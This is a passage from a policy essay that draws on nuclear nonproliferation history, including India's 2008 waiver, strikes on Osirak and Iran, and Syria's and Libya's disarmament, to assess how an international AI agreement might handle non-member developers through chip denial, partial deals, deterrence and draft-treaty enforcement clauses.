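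Because of the earlier dispute over fuel for Tarapur, India accepted permanent inspections only with guarantees of fuel supply, and it kept a right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped. The United States agreed to support a fuel reserve large enough to cover any interruption over the reactors' lifetime. If supplies still failed, it would bring together friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. These guarantees were an assurance in the sense used earlier, but they also weakened the threat behind the deal, because the reserve would also protect India from a fuel cutoff imposed as a penalty for another nuclear test.

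The 45-member Nuclear Suppliers Group had to approve a waiver for India by consensus. Six governments openly objected, and the peace organisation WILPF accused Washington of strong-arming them. On 5 September 2008 India repeated its commitments, and the next day the group granted the waiver. The waiver, reproduced in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lets suppliers sell India listed items for use in inspected civilian plants. They must tell one another about the sales they approve and meet if any of them thinks circumstances require it.

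The Nuclear Suppliers Group waiver mentions India's moratorium on nuclear tests but doesn't specify what would happen if India tested again, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) pointed out. Under the act that Congress passed in 2006 to permit the trade, the American exemption ends if India explodes another nuclear device. Other suppliers would have to decide for themselves how to respond.

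### What stayed outside

India kept eight power reactors closed to inspectors, along with its breeder reactors (which make plutonium while generating electricity), its military reactor Dhruva, its enrichment plant at Rattehalli and the plutonium it had already extracted. India alone decides whether a future reactor counts as civilian. The plan offered inspections of one plutonium-extraction plant at Tarapur during particular runs, but *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists none of India's extraction plants as open to the IAEA.

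The deal put no limit on warheads or missiles. According to the separation plan, the two governments had agreed that the deal was not meant to constrain India's weapons programme, and the Arms Control Association reported that Singh told parliament the same. Even so, India's communist parties withdrew their support from Singh's government over the deal, and the government survived a confidence vote in July 2008 by 275 to 256.

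### Did the deal help India build more weapons?

Before the deal, India mined too little uranium to run its reactors at full power. Each tonne it imported for an inspected reactor could free a tonne of its own for weapons. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warned of this in 2006, in remarks that Rediff published, and added that the deal could push Pakistan and China into closer nuclear cooperation.

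Ashley Tellis, who had advised the American side in the negotiations, replied that uranium had never limited India's arsenal. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Atoms for War* (2006), he calculated that the two military reactors needed only about 940 to 1,090 tonnes of uranium over their lifetimes. If India also used part of each of the eight power reactors closed to inspectors to make weapons material, it would need at most 21,000 to 30,000 tonnes in total, which would yield plutonium for more than 2,000 additional weapons. India was not doing this, which Tellis took as evidence that it did not want a huge arsenal.

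The two arguments are compatible. India could always have supplied its military reactors first and let its power stations run short, so the embargo did not cap its arsenal. But a large expansion would have reduced its electricity supply, and imported fuel made that loss much smaller. There is now some evidence of how much India used this opportunity to expand.

| Estimate | Indian warheads |
|---|---|
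| January 2008 | 60–70 |
| 2019 | 130–140 |
| January 2026 | about 190 |

The figures, from successive SIPRI yearbooks, imply growth of about seven warheads a year since the waiver. That is within the six to ten bombs a year that critics quoted in *Atoms for War* estimated India could make before the deal. Those critics had warned that this capacity could rise to several dozen.

The counts are estimates, based largely on how much plutonium India is thought to have made, and SIPRI called its 2008 figure conservative. The source of the plutonium is better evidence. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*, India has made its weapon-grade plutonium in the reactors CIRUS and Dhruva, and only Dhruva is still running. India therefore seems not to have used the closed power reactors to make plutonium for weapons. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026)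 gives the panel's estimate that India had produced about 730 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium by the start of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that this could be enough for 140 to 225 warheads.

The critics could still be proved right. India has also extracted roughly 11 tonnes of lower-grade plutonium from its closed power reactors, fifteen times its weapon-grade stock. It plans to use this plutonium as fuel for breeder reactors, and it began loading its first large breeder in March 2024. A breeder of that size could make several times as much weapon-grade plutonium in a year as the Dhruva reactor does. *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) raised the concern that the separation plan might allow such a rapid expansion. India has gone eighteen years without one, which suggests that it has not wanted to expand, but nothing in the deal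 would prevent it from doing so.

### Did it reward holding out?

The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008), issued on the day of the waiver, called it a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Countries such as Brazil and Sweden had to give up nuclear weapons and accept inspectors at every plant to get nuclear trade, but India got most of that trade while keeping its weapons. Governments that had accepted the stricter terms might reasonably question whether they should have.

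No member has left the NPT because of the deal. North Korea announced its withdrawal before the deal began, and Iranian politicians who want to leave cite bombing and sanctions. This supports the deal's defenders less than it seems to, because a member that left to copy India would face years of isolation with no promise of an exemption, and most members did not want a bomb anyway. India waited 34 years for its exemption, which is too long to encourage much imitation. Imitation may be a greater risk with AI, where an outsider might need to hold out for only two or three years.

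Damage was more likely to come from states that were already dissatisfied, especially Pakistan. It asked for a deal like India's, but the United States refused because of A. Q. Khan's sales of nuclear technology. In May 2009 the 65 countries in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, agreed to start negotiating a ban on making material for bombs. Pakistan has blocked the talks ever since. It argues that the waiver lets India build up its stocks, and that a ban on new production would make India's advantage permanent.

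The waiver gave Pakistan a respectable argument for a position it had other reasons to take. Pakistan had said long before 2005 that any treaty should also cover existing stocks, and it had started building a second military reactor at Khushab several years before the deal. The Conference had also failed to negotiate the treaty in the decade before Pakistan's veto. Still, India's promise to support such a treaty was one of its few commitments that concerned weapons production, and the deal helped make that promise worthless.

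China also followed the American example, but without seeking an exemption. It had joined the suppliers' group in 2004, and the group's rules forbade new reactor sales to Pakistan. After the waiver, China went ahead with two more reactors at Chashma and two much larger ones near Karachi, and it has since begun a fifth. The new reactors are at least under inspection. China said that an agreement from before 2004 covered the sales, but several other suppliers disputed this. China had sold Pakistan reactors for years and might well have continued without the waiver, but other members found it harder to insist that China obey the rule after the United States had pushed through an exemption for its own partner.

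India applied to join the suppliers' group in May 2016, with American support, and Pakistan applied a few days later. China has led the opposition, saying that members must belong to the NPT or that the group must first agree on criteria for admitting countries that do not. India is still outside the group, so it follows export rules it has no vote on, though the waiver calls for the group's chair to consult India about changes. But India joined three other export-control groups between 2016 and 2018, so the deal moved it further into the system than trade denial had.

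### Inspecting some plants and not others

India's deal extended an older practice. Before full-scope safeguards became standard, suppliers often asked for inspections only of what they had sold, and India, Pakistan and Israel still have such arrangements.

| | Open to inspectors | Closed to inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| India | 14 power reactors under the 2006 plan | Dhruva, breeders, Rattehalli enrichment plant |
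| Pakistan | Power reactors at Karachi and Chashma | Four plutonium reactors at Khushab, enrichment plants at Kahuta and Gadwal |
| Israel | A small American-supplied research reactor at Soreq | The reactor and plutonium plant at Dimona |

Inspections of a single plant can show that nobody has diverted its fuel, and they can continue after a foreign supplier withdraws. Canada stopped supplying Pakistan's first power reactor in 1976, Pakistan learned to make the fuel itself, and inspectors kept visiting. But India, Pakistan and Israel all built their weapons in other plants. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Pakistan now has about 170 warheads and Israel about 90. Pakistan had around 60 in 2008, so its arsenal has grown almost as fast as India's, even though Pakistan had no waiver. This is evidence against the idea that imported fuel drove the growth of India's arsenal, although Pakistan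 may have been building partly in response to India.

### Israel's promise to stay quiet

Israel's arrangement with the United States involves no inspections. American officials visited Dimona regularly during the 1960s, but Israel hid the underground plant where it extracted plutonium. By 1969 the Nixon administration believed that Israel had the bomb or nearly had it. Kissinger advised that the United States might have to settle for keeping Israeli possession of the bomb from becoming an established international fact.

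Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, alone on 26 September 1969. Neither government has published a record of what they said, but historians, chiefly Avner Cohen, have reconstructed the understanding from declassified papers and the two countries' later conduct. Under it, Israel would not test a nuclear weapon or announce that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing Israel to sign the NPT. American inspectors also stopped visiting Dimona.

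Israel has announced nothing since and has probably not tested a weapon, though some specialists suspect it of causing a flash that an American satellite recorded over the South Atlantic in September 1979. Its silence gave neighbouring governments less reason to start their own weapons programmes, and Egypt joined the NPT in 1981. But Washington also gave up trying to limit what Israel built, and Arab governments have complained about the exception for decades. When NPT members made the treaty permanent in 1995, those governments secured a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which has never come about. A secret exception avoids setting an official precedent, but members who can see its results will still resent it, and they cannot check its terms.

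### Not testing under a treaty that is not in force

The strongest partial restraint on nuclear weapons is the one on testing, which nearly every country observes even though the treaty banning tests is not in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested since the treaty opened for signature in 1996, and only North Korea has since 1998.

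This restraint is easier to keep than most, partly because every country faces the same limit. The countries with the most to lose from it had already tested many times and can maintain their weapons by other means. Each expects that if it tests, its rivals will too. The treaty's organisation has also built most of its worldwide network of sensors, even though the treaty has not taken effect, so a country considering a test of any size must assume others would find out.

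The norm against nuclear testing is now under more strain than at any time since the 1990s. In October 2025 Donald Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the planned tests involved no nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin responded by asking officials for proposals on preparing a Russian test. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret explosion in 2020, which China denied. The monitoring organisation had recorded two tremors too small for it to identify.

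This dispute shows the weak point of a voluntary moratorium. Governments disagree about whether it covers very small explosions, the sensors cannot reliably detect them, and the on-site inspections that could settle the matter are available only once the treaty is in force. A country that suspects its rival of cheating with such small explosions can use the suspicion to justify its own tests.

### When a partial deal adds restraint

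Members considering a partial deal with an AI developer would first have to decide how much of its work the deal must cover. India's uranium imports illustrate the risk. Suppose an outsider makes 100 units of chips a year, needs 70 for ordinary commercial services and uses the other 30 to train models that members want to limit. Members then sell it 50 more for data centres that inspectors can visit. The outsider can move 50 units of commercial work to the new chips and use 80 of its own for training. Inspectors would find every imported chip used as promised, even though the outsider had more than doubled the chips available for restricted training. To prevent this, members would have to limit the outsider's total training or require it to open some of its own data centres to inspectors for each batch of chips they sold.

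Verification has to match the scope of the limits. Inspectors in India can confirm that particular uranium stays out of bombs, but they cannot learn the size of the arsenal this way. Similarly, members could not find out what a developer was training privately by testing all its public models. A narrower promise that members can check, such as not to train models above a certain size at known sites, may be more useful than a broad one they cannot check, provided that the outsider has no large hidden sites.

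Both sides must also be able to withdraw what they give. The Congressional Research Service notes that after 2008, nuclear trade with India was left almost entirely to individual governments. If the United States now stopped supplying India over a breach, Russia or France could continue, and India could keep using the reactors and stored fuel it already has. Members of an AI agreement could keep more control by renting out computing power in their own data centres instead of selling chips, since they could cut off access within hours. The outsider would fear being cut off, and would want a rule about who decides whether it has broken the deal.

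Finally, an agreement needs to offer similar terms to similar outsiders. The suppliers exempted India by name, which Pakistan resented and which gave China a precedent. They could have set conditions open to any state outside the treaty, including an end to making bomb material, but India would probably have refused them. The ozone treaty set such conditions by letting non-members trade if they proved that they kept its limits. If an AI agreement did the same, a second outsider could try to qualify, and members would not have to explain why they had rewarded the first. Members would also have to give developers that joined more than those that only complied, perhaps a vote on the rules and earlier access to chips, or their own companies would begin asking for the outsider's terms.

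## Attacks and threats of attack on an outsider's programme

Trade bans and partial deals leave the outsider to decide whether to stop. An attack can set the outsider's work back without its agreement by destroying something it cannot quickly replace. A threat of attack works like other penalties, except that the outsider may respond by moving its work out of reach.

Most of the evidence comes from countries inside the NPT. Iraq, Syria, Libya and Iran were all members that other governments suspected of preparing to defect. Inspectors were entitled to visit the nuclear sites these countries declared, and bombing a country could lead it to withdraw that access. This risk doesn't arise with an outsider that has never admitted inspectors.

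### Iraq after the Osirak strike

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it had started up. Iraq had asked for a type of reactor that could make plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France sold it one much less suited to making plutonium. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), collects estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made. The CIA estimated about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. To make enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive rods in and out of the reactor some 1,200 times without alerting the French technicians there. It would also have needed so much extra fuel that its French supplier would have noticed.

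Reiter concludes that Osirak would probably never have led to a bomb. After the strike, Saddam Hussein brought his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, back from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. It also switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, which it could produce out of the inspectors' sight. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, arguing that leaving would look like proof of Iraq's intentions.

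Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that Israel's 1981 attack on the reactor "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". The attack also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route, but ten years later it was close to being able to make a bomb. She thinks Iraq had wanted Osirak mainly to learn skills it could use later in a reactor without inspectors (Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*). Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, told Ynet that before the strike "we were only dabbling", though Reiter thinks he exaggerates. In August 1981, within weeks of the raid, the State Department judged that it had set Iraq back temporarily and might have increased its interest in the bomb (The Independent, *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear*, 2021).

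Defenders of the strike point out that Saddam already wanted the bomb. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb* (2011) quotes captured Iraqi records from 1978 and 1979, in which he told officials that an Arab bomb would cancel out Israel's and let Iraq and its allies fight a long conventional war to retake the land lost in 1967. On this reading, Israel did not create the ambition, and its attack delayed Iraq by several years. Jeremy Tamsett, whose argument Reiter reports and disputes, adds that uranium enrichment proved too difficult for Iraq, so Saddam had no bomb when he went to war over Kuwait. The Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* reported that Israeli leaders were making a similar claim in September 1990.

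Both readings can be largely right. Saddam could have wanted a bomb for years but ordered a large, organised effort only after the strike. The strike may not have caused all of that growth, because Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980 and might have expanded the programme anyway. Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 does not show that the strike worked either, since Iraqi scientists had not yet finished designing a weapon of any kind. In August 1990 they had one working centrifuge, and Jafar expected enough uranium for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, Iraq might well have had a bomb within fifteen years of the strike.

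### Sixteen attacks on nuclear sites

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann examined sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 that states had ordered to delay the target's ability to build a bomb. They found that peacetime strikes caused only fairly small delays. Wartime raids were less successful because attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were.

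The encouraging half of this result depends on very few cases. Only two of the attacks took place in peacetime, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and historians still disagree about the effect of the attack on Iraq. In 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Syria cleared the site, denied that the building had been a reactor and is not known to have started another. That is the clearest success on the list, but Syria had little nuclear industry of its own to rebuild with, and civil war broke out less than four years later.

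*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) explains why these two strikes achieved what they did. Both countries had put the essential work at a single site, which Israel had located. Both also depended on foreign suppliers, who could refuse to help them rebuild, as France did with Osirak. Iran, by contrast, had spread out its plants, might have had secret ones, and had enough experts to rebuild.

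The research also found that strikes delayed programmes when they came long before the danger was imminent, which is when international law supports them least. The Security Council condemned the Osirak strike, said Iraq deserved compensation and called on Israel to join the NPT, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*. International law would also give little support to an early attack on an AI developer, which might not yet have built anything dangerous and, as an outsider, would have broken no promise.

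Braut-Hegghammer suggests, as a plausible hypothesis, that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much. One that is partway there may give up or try harder. One that can already make its own bomb material may speed up, because it has less to rebuild and more people with an interest in rebuilding. Her example of this last kind, in 2011, was Iran.

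### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Donald Trump said the strikes had obliterated them. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards estimated up to two years. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, holds that the attacks crippled the programme. Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2025), written after the first day's bombing, argued that Israel could not destroy what Iran had learned, and that Iran could use more efficient centrifuges to rebuild faster. It also wrongly predicted that the United States would stay out.

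A second war began on 28 February 2026. Its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and American and Israeli forces hit nuclear sites again, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). In October, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. This is the best evidence that the attacks worked. Sixteen months after the first war's strikes, the known plants were still out of use, longer than even the most pessimistic estimates. But this took a second war, and Grossi could speak only about the places his agency could observe.

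Nobody outside Iran knows what has happened to its enriched uranium. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that the often-cited figure of 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% is for the stock on 13 June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency hasn't been able to establish the stock's size or location since. By the agency's usual yardstick, that much uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

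IAEA inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told them about on 12 June 2025. They were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear*, relays a Reuters report that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Israeli and American planners will probably allow for the worst case, even though, as Libnanews points out, being unable to check is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. Their own earlier strikes may therefore have given them a reason to strike again.

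The agency pulled its inspectors out by the end of June 2025 for their safety. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that they had been ready to return for many months, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September, but the agency's November report, described by Hürriyet Daily News, records no access to other sites. That month Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not see the damaged plants until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's demands. Iran is now setting conditions on access that it owed under the treaty before the strikes.

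Jafar's advice to Saddam in 1981 may help explain why Iran is still only debating whether to leave the NPT. Leaving would look like a decision to build the bomb and could lead to another attack, while staying in and refusing inspections has so far had milder consequences for Iran.

For years, Iran kept the ability to build a nuclear bomb quickly without building one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes the theory that this ability deters attack, because an enemy fears that a strike would prompt the country to build a bomb, and the opposite risk that it invites a preventive strike. The ability did not protect Iran from attack in 2025. Another government could conclude that such a programme isn't worth having, or that it should hide its programme and finish the bomb. Narang and Vaddi (2025), in *The North Korean Way of Proliferation*, worry about what would-be nuclear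 powers have learned from the strikes but think the United States can still discourage them.

### Deals made under threat

A threat can remove more weapons than an attack would. In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead. Within weeks, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of these left the country by June 2014. Bombing could not have destroyed most of that stock and might have released some of it.

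But Syria kept using chemical weapons. Investigators from the United Nations and the convention's inspection body, the OPCW, found that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on towns in 2014 and 2015 and used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Syria was by then a member of the convention, so this was defection. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the 2017 attack. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had killed 43 people with chlorine at Douma in April 2018. The threat had worked on the stocks Syria declared, which inspectors could weigh and ship out. It worked much less well on what Syria had not declared, and on chlorine, an industrial chemical that any country may keep. An AI developer that gave up its largest known data centre under threat could similarly continue with undeclared chips.

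Libya complied more fully. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British teams removed the nuclear equipment, much of it still in crates, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions within a year. In 2011 Gaddafi's army attacked a popular uprising. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft helped the rebels, who overthrew Gaddafi and, in October, killed him.

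A few days into the 2011 air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. In 2018, John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, suggested Libya as a model for disarming North Korea. North Korea again made the comparison with Libya and threatened to call off a planned summit with Trump. The strikes cannot explain why North Korea built nuclear weapons, since it had already tested two before 2011, but they do give it a strong argument against surrendering them.

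The Western governments could answer that they had kept their side of the deal, which concerned weapons and did not protect Gaddafi from the consequences of a civil war eight years later. That would be little comfort to another ruler, because someone who gives up a weapon fears every later attack it might have prevented, whatever the reason for the attack, and no government can promise never to quarrel with him again. A pause requires a smaller promise than the permanent surrender of models and chips, and the promise is much easier to make credible, because a developer that has paused can start again if the members break it.

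### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some writers on AI expect rival powers to threaten each other's projects even without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, by sabotage if possible and by military attack if necessary. This threat would deter states from trying. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to behave this way anyway, but they also think governments should make the balance more stable.

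Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three premises, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney puts this at about 70%.
2. If so, China will act against American projects strongly enough to delay them by at least six months (about 60%).
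3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks delay American AI development. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and the second depends partly on the third, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to retaliate. The same reasoning applies if the countries are reversed, or if the rival is Russia, which has more reason to sabotage because it cannot compete.

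China would have to notice the danger in time. Delaney expects Chinese spies to see much of what American laboratories are doing, because those laboratories are not very secure. However, they could see a project without knowing what it will lead to. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will develop into superintelligence, and a sudden breakthrough could leave no time to react. China might also see no need to attack if it expects to copy American models soon after they appear, though its shortage of chips could stop it from making full use of them.

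Critics also object that nobody can say what would justify an attack. A lead in AI grows gradually, unlike a nuclear strike, which is unmistakable. The United States could add chips and enlarge training runs in small steps, none of which would look worth a war. Even recursive self-improvement, the usual candidate for a limit, has no clear starting point. Defenders reply that vague limits can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if it knew that nobody would fire. Defenders add that China would start with minor sabotage, which would show where its limits are and leave time to negotiate. This reply is weaker than the first, because the target can learn China's limits from sabotage only if it knows who did it and what would make it stop. Secret sabotage could easily look like an accident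 or the work of criminals.

A threatened developer can also protect itself by moving its chips underground or spreading training across many sites. According to the replies that Delaney collects, today's chips sit in a few large, vulnerable data centres, and protecting them would take time and money, which might let the rival catch up. A developer that suspected tampering might also not trust its own models with military work. Iran's experience supports both sides. It built the Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, beyond the reach of Israel's bombs though not of America's, but construction took years.

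*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to make the balance safer by keeping large data centres away from cities, agreeing in advance on each level of response, and allowing inspections. Delaney adds that supporters should also want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see in and have options other than missiles. This creates a serious risk, because if China can watch and sabotage a laboratory, China or a criminal gang can also steal a dangerous model from it.

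The threat also needs to come with an assurance that the state making it will limit its own programme. Delaney argues that the United States would be unlikely to back down if China attacked its projects while racing ahead with its own, so China would have to accept limits too. Each side would then need to check that the other was keeping to its limits, which would bring them close to the kind of agreement that the threat was supposed to make unnecessary.

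### When the target has nuclear weapons

Having nuclear weapons does not stop every attack. In 1991 Iraq fired some 40 missiles at Israel, including at least one aimed at the Dimona nuclear complex. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Saddam believed that his chemical weapons would deter Israel from a nuclear reply, and Israel did not retaliate at all. India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases in May 2025 and stopped after four days. But these attacks were limited, and none destroyed anything essential to the target.

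A leading AI power might well see an attack big enough to hold it back as the start of a general war, because its data centres also serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation did not explain when states held back from attacking nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. This research offers limited guidance on AI, because it concerned countries seeking the bomb, few of which could have retaliated with one. Retaliation can be a serious worry even without a nuclear threat. An American general, Gary Luck, warned that if the United States bombed North Korea's reactor as Israel had bombed Osirak, "they will be coming south".

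A single strike has also rarely been enough to stop a programme. Iraq rebuilt in secret until another war stopped it, and Iran's attackers struck again within nine months. The United States or China would recover from one attack faster than Iraq or Iran, because it has the engineers, the money and copies of its models. The attacker would have to strike repeatedly, giving a nuclear power a new reason to retaliate each time. Small acts of sabotage are more likely between such rivals, but they would probably delay a project by only weeks or months and encourage the victim to hide its next project.

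Force would be most likely to delay an outsider that had no nuclear weapons, had bought all its chips abroad and kept them in one or two data centres. But an outsider so dependent on imports is also the easiest to stop by refusing to sell it more chips. Members considering an attack on it, perhaps under a clause like the one on the use of force in MIRI's draft treaty, would usually do better to refuse those sales, which would also allow any inspectors already there to stay.

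## What draft AI agreements would do about non-members

The most detailed plans for dealing with outsiders to an AI agreement are drafts by researchers. The longest, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and has nearly the same rules but a different governing body. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a shorter and milder treaty, which Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil.

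Miotti later worked with Amadori, Alfour and Behrens on an agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China. Middle powers here are countries with significant economies that cannot compete with those two in AI.

| | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Miotti | Middle-power agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What members withhold from outsiders | AI chips, chipmaking machines, restricted research | The same | Nothing specified | AI hardware and software, and purchases of AI services |
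| Who decides | The US and China, by consensus | A council of 15, mostly by majority | The members, who would negotiate to create an agency | Penalties tied in advance to red lines |
| Last resort | Military action | Military action | Report to the UN Security Council | Military action, as self-defence |

### What MIRI's draft would require

Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would also put every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility.

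Leading developers already train models well above these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, estimates that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025.

Article I reserves supervised AI work for members, who alone may own or run chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The book's draft has the same rule. This rule cannot bind outsiders, but Article II requires members to assume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits, including by outsiders, aims at superintelligence. A company in an outside country that trained another DeepSeek-V3 to answer customers' questions would therefore count as trying to build superintelligence, which is one of the draft's conditions for using force.

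Members can submit medium-sized runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴, for approval, but the articles give outsiders no way to do so, even if they want to comply.

The limits would also treat countries unequally. Members could keep running the models they had trained before the agreement, much as the five nuclear-weapon states kept their bombs under the NPT. A country with no large model of its own could use openly released ones, which would leave it better off than India was in 1968. But it still could not build an equivalent, and its government might object that the agreement is discriminatory, as India has always said of the NPT.

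### How far chip denial would reach

Under Article VI, members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another but refuse to sell outsiders the chips or the machines that make them. Article VIII would bar members from publishing, teaching or collaborating on prohibited research, so outsiders would also lose access to that research.

This meets one condition from the nuclear and ozone treaties, since members would control goods that an outsider cannot easily replace. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines TSMC uses to print the finest circuits.

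But refusing new sales does not affect chips that an outsider already has. Scher and colleagues estimate that 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ calculations in about 12 days, and 100 could do it in about four months. At 2025 prices, 1,000 would cost roughly $31 million. Many countries could therefore break the training limit with chips they bought before the agreement, though a model of that size would probably be far from superintelligence.

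The danger from such a cluster would grow as algorithms improved. The number of calculations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for three years, 1,000 chips could do what 27,000 could at the start. Progress should slow if researchers in the United States and China stop working on better algorithms, but it might not end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that better algorithms are likely to make superintelligence possible on widely accessible hardware in the long run. If so, denying chips to outsiders would only delay the danger, and members would have to use that time to bring them into the agreement.

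Outsiders could still rent chips in members' data centres, where monitoring would show whether they were being used for prohibited training. This is probably the draft's most useful provision for influencing outsiders, because members could cut off access if an outsider began restricted work elsewhere. Scher and colleagues mention that members could ban such rentals later. They would let people keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, this did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. That reasoning becomes less reliable as models get better at AI research.

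### From sanctions to force

Article XII allows any member to act against a state, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that the state is developing superintelligence or is about to. The member should normally start with trade sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy them by military attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on similar threats between rivals that have no agreement. Under Article XII, the other members would promise in advance not to retaliate for a measured attack or treat it as a provocation.

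The outsider and its allies would have made no such promise. The draft bases the right to attack on self-defence, which the UN Charter permits, but extends that right to pre-emptive action against a project that may be far from finished. Members cannot widen the Charter's self-defence exception against outsiders by agreeing among themselves.

The gradual steps are also not guaranteed, because a member may skip them in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". Almost any large training run could qualify as time-sensitive, since it may take only weeks. An outsider that feared an attack without warning would have a reason to hide its chips as soon as members started to complain.

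The clause on force gives outsiders some assurance. A member that attacks must announce what it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. It must end the attack once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, or once the outsider has verifiably given up the chips. It may not annex territory or use the attack as a pretext for changing the government. That last promise addresses a ruler's fear of being overthrown, though a ruler might doubt it after what happened in Libya.

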